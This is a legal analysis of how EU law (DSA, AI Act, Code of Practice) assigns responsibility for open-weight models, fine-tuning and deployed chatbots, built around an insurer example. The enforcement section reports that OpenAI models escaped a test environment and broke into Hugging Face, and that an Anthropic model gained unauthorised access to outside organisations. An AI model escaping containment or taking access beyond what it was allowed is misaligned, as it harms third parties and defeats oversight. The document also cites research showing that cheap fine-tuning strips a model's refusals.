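Repositories can delete a model, block access to it or make users ask before downloading, but they can't recall copies already downloaded. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan, let it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan". *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model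 online with more warnings and without the one-click demo, but the staff later blocked access completely.

One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale agree that this makes moderation harder. A moderator can judge an offensive picture by looking at it, but the same model may be used to research hate speech on one computer and to produce it on another, and the repository's moderators see neither use. Gorwa and Veale also argue that models contain content, since generative models can sometimes reproduce material from their training data.

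Hugging Face has since adopted a content policy that forbids, among other things, illegal material, harassment, and sexual content that involves minors or was made without the depicted person's consent. Civitai, which specialises in image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Copyright complaints are another common reason for removal. These rules work for models built to do harm, but a model that merely gives poor medical answers doesn't break them.

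Individuals who adapt other people's models supply much of what repositories hold. For *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026), 19 such creators, all living in the United States and working on image models, discussed a set of rules based on Civitai's. Twelve agreed that platforms must act decisively against models that can cause serious harm. The other seven had reservations, mostly because they couldn't be confident that their own models were safe. They had built on models whose training they knew little about, and they couldn't see what users did with the results. One creator had come across pornographic images that someone had made with his model against his wishes.

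Seventeen of the 19 creators relied heavily on communities of other creators, mostly on the chat service Discord. Norms there mainly protected members from having their models copied without credit. Members didn't strictly enforce bans on explicit content unless the content harmed a member. Kang and colleagues suggest that platforms should work with these communities, but on this evidence the communities would protect creators better than they would protect the public.

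The sample is small, and in pilot interviews the researchers noticed people giving answers that made them look good, so real enthusiasm for the rules may be lower. It is unclear how far the findings apply to language models. But the insurer could easily have a similar problem if it downloaded a compressed copy uploaded by a hobbyist instead of the developer's original.

### The Digital Services Act

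The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets duties for companies that carry or store other people's information. It defines a hosting service as one that stores information its users supply, at their request. A model repository fits this definition because it stores weights that users upload. Hugging Face and Civitai also make uploads public, so they very probably count as online platforms, a kind of hosting service with extra duties.

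A company that rents out servers is a hosting service too, since the Act's preamble names cloud computing and web hosting as examples. It is not normally an online platform if it only provides the infrastructure for someone else's website or application. The insurer, which rents the servers, is not a host for the chatbot's answers, because its own system writes them.

Every hosting service must let people report illegal content and must give users reasons when it removes their material. If it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must tell the authorities. Online platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions, give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" and suspend users who often post clearly illegal content. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue are exempt from most of these extra duties. Civitai may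 qualify for the exemption, but Hugging Face is too big.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content that it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Article 8 prevents EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity. A host doesn't lose its protection just because it searches voluntarily.

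Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2023 that model marketplaces were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" between platform law and AI law. That now looks too strong for the DSA, because its duties on reporting and giving reasons apply to model repositories as they do to other hosts. But they are right about the harder problem, which is that the DSA's duties depend on content being illegal, and it is rarely obvious that a file of numbers is illegal. Under the DSA, a notice gives the host knowledge only if it lets a moderator recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, and few people could write such a notice about a model.

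It is less clear how the Act treats a cloud company that runs the model itself. The protection covers information the customer supplied, and text that AWS's computers generate on Bedrock arguably doesn't qualify. AWS's terms make the output the customer's content, which settles the matter between AWS and the customer, but a court could still take a different view in a claim by an injured third party.

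### Who would have to notice the chest-pain answer?

The repository has no duty to monitor the model after the download. The insurer's fine-tuned copy is on other servers, and the dangerous sentence never appeared on the repository's site. vLLM's contributors supplied a free program and have no connection to the insurer.

The cloud provider stores the chatbot's logs but has no contractual duty to read them, and EU countries cannot impose a general duty to do so. The policyholder's family could send the provider a notice under the DSA, but a mistaken medical sentence is probably not illegal content in itself, and removing it would destroy the evidence the family needs. The family would do better to ask the insurer to preserve the logs.

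The guard-model vendor is the supplier most likely to owe the insurer something, but only if the contract provides for it. Its software checked the answer and let it through, but the vendor did not see the answer because the guard model runs on the insurer's machines. The insurer could have asked for a category covering urgent symptoms, a tested catch rate on German health questions and a deadline for fixing known gaps. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act can require a supplier to give the maker of a high-risk system information and technical access, but it does not require the supplier to monitor conversations.

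The insurer holds the logs and employs people who could read them. It also chose a route where no supplier filters or monitors anything by default, so a dangerous answer will go unnoticed unless the insurer looks for it or a policyholder complains.

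## What does the EU AI Act ask of those who build or modify a model?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, gives the developer of the insurer's model some duties that no licence can waive, even if the developer has never heard of the insurer. Most of these duties concern documents. Only the developers of the most capable models have to address what their models write, and only where it poses large-scale dangers.

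### Why models have their own rules

Under the Act, an AI system is a working product, such as the insurer's chatbot with its instructions, guard model and chat window. The model is one component of that system. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal set rules only for systems, and their strictness depended on how the system was used. Software for sorting job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach suits large language models poorly, because a developer can finish training one without knowing whether customers will use it to write code or to give medical advice.

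The final Act has duties for both the developer and the insurer. If it bound only one of them, either the insurer would have to answer for training data and tests it never saw, or the developer would have to answer for uses it could not foresee. The lawyer Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the split mainly by control. The developer controls the training data and the built-in safety mechanisms, while the deploying firm controls who uses the system and whether a person checks its answers.

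The Act's rules for models cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP (single calculations) to train and can produce language, or images or video from text. A model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much training, so practically any model a firm would use for a chatbot qualifies.

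The duties fall on the model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A developer outside the EU can be a provider too. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository. Self-hosting doesn't change this, because the European Commission (2025) lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market. Anthropic would therefore still have a provider's duties if Claude ran on a European bank's own servers.

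A developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a firm gets the model outside the EU and builds it into a product for the EU market, that firm becomes the provider of the whole model. The exclusion in Meta's Llama 4 licence is probably too narrow, since people in the EU may still use products built on the model.

### What every provider owes

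Article 53 of the Act has four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- Keep technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, including the results, and hand it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises model providers) on request.
- Give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
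- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The second duty is the most useful to the insurer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must offer this information proactively, and it covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the technical requirements for integration and the sources of the training data. A good document might show that nobody had tested the model on German medical questions. But Article 53 sets no standard for the quality of the model's answers, so a provider that truthfully describes its model as poor at recognising emergencies has met the article's requirements.

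### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

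OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model shows how close an open model can come to the threshold. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the total is 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. This is under a third of the threshold, although the Commission also counts some work that the reported hours might leave out, such as generating private synthetic training data.

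A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not really among the most advanced. It cannot escape by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission doesn't accept them as a reason to take a model off the list. Article 55 requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
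- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties last as long as the model is in use. They are more relevant to the chatbot's answers than anything in Article 53. But a single insurer's false reassurance about chest pain is very unlikely to count as a systemic risk, because the failure is local and much weaker models could make the same mistake.

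The incident reporting rules could still cover the insurer's case. The Commission treats a model malfunction as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, and the Act's list of harms includes death and serious damage to a person's health. If the insurer's model were above the threshold and its answer contributed to the policyholder's heart attack, the developer would arguably have to report the case. But the developer could do so only if somebody told it what had happened, and the insurer has no obvious reason to.

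### What the open-source exemption removes

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish the summary of training content, because releasing weights reveals little about either. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

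The exemption depends on the licence and on how the provider makes money. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. Mistral's revenue limit for Devstral 2 fails this test. Moonshot's naming rule for Kimi K2 is harder to judge, because the Commission allows terms that ensure attribution. A provider can sell optional support and keep the exemption, but loses it if customers must buy support before they can use the model.

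A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but the Commission accepts specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A narrow ban on building weapons would presumably be acceptable, but it's less clear whether a long list of forbidden uses, like the one attached to the older Gemma models, would be.

Teichmann justifies the lighter treatment on the grounds that the developer loses control of the model, which shifts the burden to whoever deploys it. This justifies lifting duties to supervise use, but the exemption removes duties to explain the model. A firm that runs the model on its own needs that explanation more than a customer whose supplier still runs the filters.

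The Commission's conditions partly make up for this. To qualify, a provider must publish information on how to use the model, including at least its capabilities and limitations. The insurer would therefore get something like a model card, but couldn't insist on the fuller documentation.

### Safeguards after release in the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what "mitigate" means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides some of the missing detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

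Under the safety chapter, a provider chooses mitigations that suit the way it releases the model and that withstand attacks, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, releasing in stages, and giving other firms tools for reducing the risk. For open weights, the realistic options are to change the weights, delay the release or provide a tool such as a guard model.

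Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release. They can collect user feedback, open reporting channels, search public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, or analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. The developer of a self-hosted model generally cannot analyse its logs. To find serious incidents, signatories can search police and media reports and make it easier for firms and users to report problems. The developer of the insurer's model might well learn of the heart attack from a newspaper. Signatories must report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health.

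The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, sets out four roles that a signatory must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that risk management works. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility within the developer, but it answers a narrower question than the insurer's because it doesn't cover how the developer and its customers share responsibility.

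Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it complies in another adequate way, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, although the Commission may reduce a company's fine for commitments the company has carried out.

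The table shows which duties bear on what a model writes.

| Duty | Who owes it | Does it concern outputs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for authorities | All providers except exempt open-source ones | No, a document only |
| Information for firms that build on the model | All providers except exempt open-source ones | No, but it can help those firms choose filters |
| Copyright policy | All providers | Mostly training data; signatories of the Code's copyright chapter also try to prevent infringing outputs |
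| Summary of training content | All providers | No, a document only |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Systemic-risk providers | Yes, under test conditions |
| Mitigating systemic risk | Systemic-risk providers | Yes, for dangers on a large scale |
| Reporting serious incidents | Systemic-risk providers | Yes, after the harm |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic-risk providers | Not directly; it protects the model from theft and tampering |

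### When fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

According to the Act's preamble, fine-tuning such as the insurer's can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the firm that did the fine-tuning becomes the provider.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than one third of the compute (the number of operations) used to train the original.

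A firm often can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. If so, it uses a fixed figure, which is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose the insurer used 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model that had taken 10^25 to train. That is 0.01% of the original training compute, and the insurer would have needed about 3,300 times as much to reach a third.

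| What the insurer knows about the original | Threshold in operations | The insurer's 10^21 as a share of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It took 10^25 operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.03% |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.03% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3% |

Even 10^21 operations is a high estimate. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the insurer trained a model of 100 billion parameters on 20 million tokens of text, going through the text three times, it would use 6 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^7, or about 4 × 10^19 operations. An ordinary company adapting a model to its own documents will not come near the threshold.

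A firm that did cross the threshold would need to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too. The firm would then have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55, which would be very demanding for anyone except a large AI company.

Who modifies the model also matters. When a customer fine-tunes through a developer's API, the developer normally keeps the weights, and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model. The insurer is clearly the modifier because it downloaded its copy.

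The test appears unchanged since 2025. The Commission still has the July 2025 guidelines on its website, and its FAQ repeats the one-third figure. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has also left room for changes, noting that few modifications would meet the test at first and that more might later.

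### Is compute the right measure?

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes its safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less severely.

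Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on ten examples of 500 tokens, each used ten times, takes about 3 × 10^16 operations by the same six-operations estimate. This is three billionths of the compute used for a model trained with 10^25 operations. The Commission's test would have to be around a hundred million times stricter to cover this fine-tuning, and it would then cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model.

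In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a check on whether the change introduces a risk or worsens an existing one. One of their examples is a model that gives harmful advice in sensitive conversations because the people who fine-tuned it left out psychological warning signs. The insurer's leaflets could have left a similar gap for symptoms of a heart attack. Teichmann also wants guidance on when a fine-tuner becomes a provider, perhaps based on how much the model's behaviour has changed or whether the firm uses it for a high-risk purpose.

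The Commission prefers compute for several reasons. A modification that large probably involved a lot of new data, which makes the duties on copyright and training summaries worthwhile. The original provider also can't reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the systemic risk. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original model's compute treats small and large models alike, because the same new data takes more compute on a larger model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't have to meet all the obligations after a small change.

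Another advantage of compute is that a firm can estimate it before starting. Under a risk-based test, every hospital or insurer would have to run a safety evaluation just to find out its legal category.

I think Hacker and Holweg are right about safety, but making the insurer a model provider would do little for its policyholders. The insurer would have to describe its leaflets and summarise their content, but the chatbot could still tell someone with chest pain to wait.

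Their proposal for testing is more useful. The developer would test the original model on general benchmarks, and the firm that adapted it would test the result in its real setting. A firm that keeps an unmodified copy can also run the same question through both versions. If the advice to wait appears only in the fine-tuned version's answer to the policyholder, the leaflets are the likely cause. Such duties fit better in the Act's rules for systems, including Article 25 on firms that build or change high-risk products, than in its rules for models.

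For models with systemic risk, the Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should do some of this work. If only very large modifications are unforeseeable, the developer should foresee small ones, including attempts to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI did this kind of work when it tested deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act's model rules don't require anyone to check how a small modification affects safety.

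### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties took effect, so that extension doesn't cover it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office carries out this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began.

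The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, and they went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

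Most of the attention has since gone to two incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The answers on monitoring could show how much the Commission expects developers to know about the ways customers use their models.

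Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The dispute may be mainly about timing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No fine under these rules has come to light so far. Draft rules from October could give the Commission up to ten years to impose one, because each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit, according to *EU draft lets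 AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

In September, a Commission spokesman also pointed out that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These would be powerful measures against a model that runs on its developer's servers. With open weights, a recall would stop the developer from offering the model, but the insurer's copy would keep running.

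The insurer can complain to the AI Office through a channel the office has opened for firms that build on other companies' models. It could report that a provider had failed to supply the required documentation or, for a model with systemic risk, had neglected its safety duties. A complaint that the model gave one policyholder bad medical advice would probably fail, because that alone doesn't breach Article 53 or Article 55.

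## What does the EU AI Act ask of those who build on or deploy a model?

Fine-tuning on leaflets takes far too little compute to make the insurer the provider of a model. The insurer is still the provider of an AI system, because it built the chatbot and offers it to policyholders under its own name. If it had bought a finished chatbot from a vendor, it would normally be a deployer, with fewer duties.

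The roles of provider and deployer matter most for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or pricing health insurance. The provider of a high-risk system must test and document it, and the deployer must supervise it. Those rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act sets only a few requirements for an ordinary chatbot, and hardly any concern the content of its answers.

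### Who is the provider of a system?

A company is a system's provider if it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Building a tool for the company's own staff counts as putting it into service. A deployer uses a system under its authority for professional purposes. The insurer is both, since it built the chatbot and runs it.

A firm's role under the EU AI Act doesn't depend on where the model runs. A firm that builds its own chatbot on Claude through an API is the provider of that chatbot, while Anthropic remains the provider of the model. But moving in-house often changes a firm's role, because a firm that gives up a finished product usually has to build the replacement. A company whose staff use ChatGPT is a deployer. If it downloads gpt-oss and connects it to its own chat window, it becomes a provider.

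A firm can also become a provider without writing any code. AOK Plus, for example, gets its AI agents from vendors. It could be a provider or just a deployer, depending on who had the agents developed and whose name they carry.

### What an ordinary chatbot has to do

Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing it, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The provider of a chatbot has two duties under it:

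- Disclosure. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the conversation starts, unless this is obvious.
- Marking. The provider must make generated text, images, audio and video detectable as artificial by a machine, as far as this is technically feasible.

Marking is harder for text than for pictures. One method is a watermark: the software slightly favours certain words, creating a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. A two-sentence answer has too few words for a reliable pattern. Self-hosting leaves this problem with the insurer, because its own servers generate the text and the model's developer cannot add a mark before the text reaches the reader.

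In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text.

Deployers must disclose deepfakes, AI-written publications on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A private reply to a policyholder is none of these. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published its guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began.

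The amended Article 4 also requires providers and deployers to take "measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

None of these duties would have changed the answer about chest pain. The policyholder would have known that a machine wrote it, and a detector might have confirmed that. But the Act does not require the provider of an ordinary chatbot to filter answers, test their accuracy, keep logs or have anyone read flagged conversations. Regulating by purpose saves small firms a lot of money, but it works less well for a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, which will answer a medical question as readily as one about opening hours unless somebody prevents it.

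### The ban on intimate images made without consent

The Act also bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, and the first eight bans have applied since February 2025. Two might concern a chatbot: using manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting weaknesses such as old age or disability. Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Neither covers a chatbot that is merely wrong about a symptom, because it isn't manipulating the user or exploiting a weakness.

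The 2026 amendments added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

The ban applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider may not supply a system intended for making such material. It also may not supply a system that, without significant technical changes, foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless the provider has put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

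The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists safeguards that could qualify, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports from the public. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring output moderation from the maker of an ordinary system.

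An advertising agency that downloads an open-weight image model and builds a picture tool for its clients is the provider of that tool. It therefore needs safeguards against a client who uploads a colleague's photo and asks the tool to undress her. If the tool has no such safeguards and does this on request, the agency is in breach. A client who uses the same unprotected tool to advertise shoes is not in breach, and the ban on use doesn't cover images generated by accident.

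The obligations of the image model's developer are less clear. The ban covers AI systems, and a file of weights alone is normally only a model. But the lawmakers say in the preamble that corrections after misuse should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases. A developer that publishes a ready-to-run image program is therefore probably subject to the ban.

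The insurer's chatbot writes only text, so it is very unlikely to fall under this ban. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban through when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list. EDRi also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

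### When a chatbot counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs independent assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its provider can intend it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, or risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A system for a listed use can be exempt from this classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics.

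The classification therefore depends heavily on the intended purpose. The Commission published draft guidelines on this on 19 May 2026, which Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) summarise in *AI Act Update* for clients of the law firm Skadden. Authorities may infer the purpose from advertising and technical documents. A contract term forbidding high-risk use is not enough on its own if other material suggests it. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version of the guidelines.

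The insurer's chatbot would not be high-risk if it only explained benefits and helped people find forms. That would change if the insurer advertised it with "Not sure whether you need a doctor? Ask us." Software intended to diagnose patients or sort them by urgency is usually a medical device that needs an independent assessment, and Annex III separately lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. Medical device law already applies, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

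The insurer might keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category by describing it as a guide to benefits and not mentioning symptoms. But policyholders would still ask about chest pain, and an authority could point out that the insurer trained the model on leaflets about illnesses, which suggests it expected such questions.

### How Article 25 divides responsibility

Article 25 determines who is responsible when one company builds on or changes another's product. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the amended version, which has five paragraphs.

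Under paragraph 1, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

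A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check, before a high-risk system goes on the market, that it meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives an example. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

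CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify. The HR department might retrain the system on the latest year of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Either change can shift the risk without anyone changing the code. CERRE says that changes to filters, guardrails and safety thresholds can also alter a system's risk. A firm that loosened its guard model to reduce false alarms could therefore conceivably become the provider of a high-risk system it had only been using.

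Under paragraph 2, the original provider is no longer considered the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this cooperation includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can opt out of this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores the prohibition still becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties but no right to assistance.

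Under paragraph 3, if a high-risk AI safety component is sold with a product such as a lift under the product manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the component's provider.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amendments added "model" to this list. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if they release them under an open-source licence. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

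Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets and intellectual property, though it mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3. The amendments also made breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A supplier that refused to cooperate could therefore risk a fine as well as the loss of a customer.

### A recruiting tool built on a general-purpose system

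CERRE considers a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system, not itself high-risk, and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a carefully written prompt, sends it through the API, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate.

A company that changes a chat system's purpose to recruitment, a use listed in Annex III, becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even if it has not altered the model or the chat system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to manage risks, check the quality of any data it uses for training or testing, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. It can carry out the conformity assessment for a recruitment tool itself, but must then register the tool in an EU database and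 keep monitoring it.

The company will need the supplier's help with some of this. It can test how the tool ranks applicants with career breaks or foreign degrees, but the supplier may already know of failures that the company would take months to find. Paragraph 2 requires the supplier to share them unless it has opted out. OpenAI's usage policy may not be clear enough to count as an opt-out, since it allows automated high-stakes decisions with human review. But a supplier may be able to avoid the duty by adding one clear sentence to its terms, and if most suppliers do so, the new list of things to share will have little effect.

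CERRE then considers a variation in which the company gives all its employees the chat system as a general assistant. HR staff still rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether this changes the system's purpose. The draft guidelines suggest that some of these uses could be high-risk. Simon and colleagues report that the guidelines treat software that analyses CVs and produces suitability scores as high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision.

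CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers just because of what their staff type. This is reasonable, since a company can't do a conformity assessment for every question an employee might ask. But a high threshold would let a firm avoid the rules by giving its recruiters a general assistant instead of a purpose-built tool, even though job applicants would be no better off.

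### What deployers of high-risk systems owe

Article 26 contains the duties of a company that uses a high-risk system. The main ones are to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- ensure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents;
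- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

A self-hosting firm normally controls all its logs, so it has to keep all of them. A firm that uses a vendor's system with zero data retention may control very few, so it should specify in the contract who keeps the records. Otherwise it may have nothing to show an authority after an incident.

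The deployer has to report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities. If the insurer built the system itself, it is both provider and deployer, and no outside company will review what went wrong unless the insurer asks one to.

### When the insurer sets prices

This example uses a private insurer with the same set-up, because German statutory health funds charge members by income rather than health. The insurer uses the model behind its chatbot to process application forms and doctors' letters and produce a risk score and a suggested premium. An employee usually accepts the suggestion.

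Annex III lists this use, and scoring an applicant's health is profiling, so the insurer can't claim the exception for minor tasks. It is the provider because it built the system for its own use under its own name, and also the deployer. Nobody is an "initial provider" who must help it under paragraph 2 of Article 25, because the insurer started from a bare model and not from somebody else's system. It depends on agreements with its suppliers under paragraph 4:

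| Supplier | Must it make an agreement under paragraph 4? |
| --- | --- |
| Vendor of the guard model | Yes, if it sells the software commercially |
| Cloud provider | Probably, as a supplier of services used in the system |
| vLLM, the program that runs the model | No, it is an open-source tool |
| Developer of the open-weight model | Yes on the wording, despite the open-source licence |

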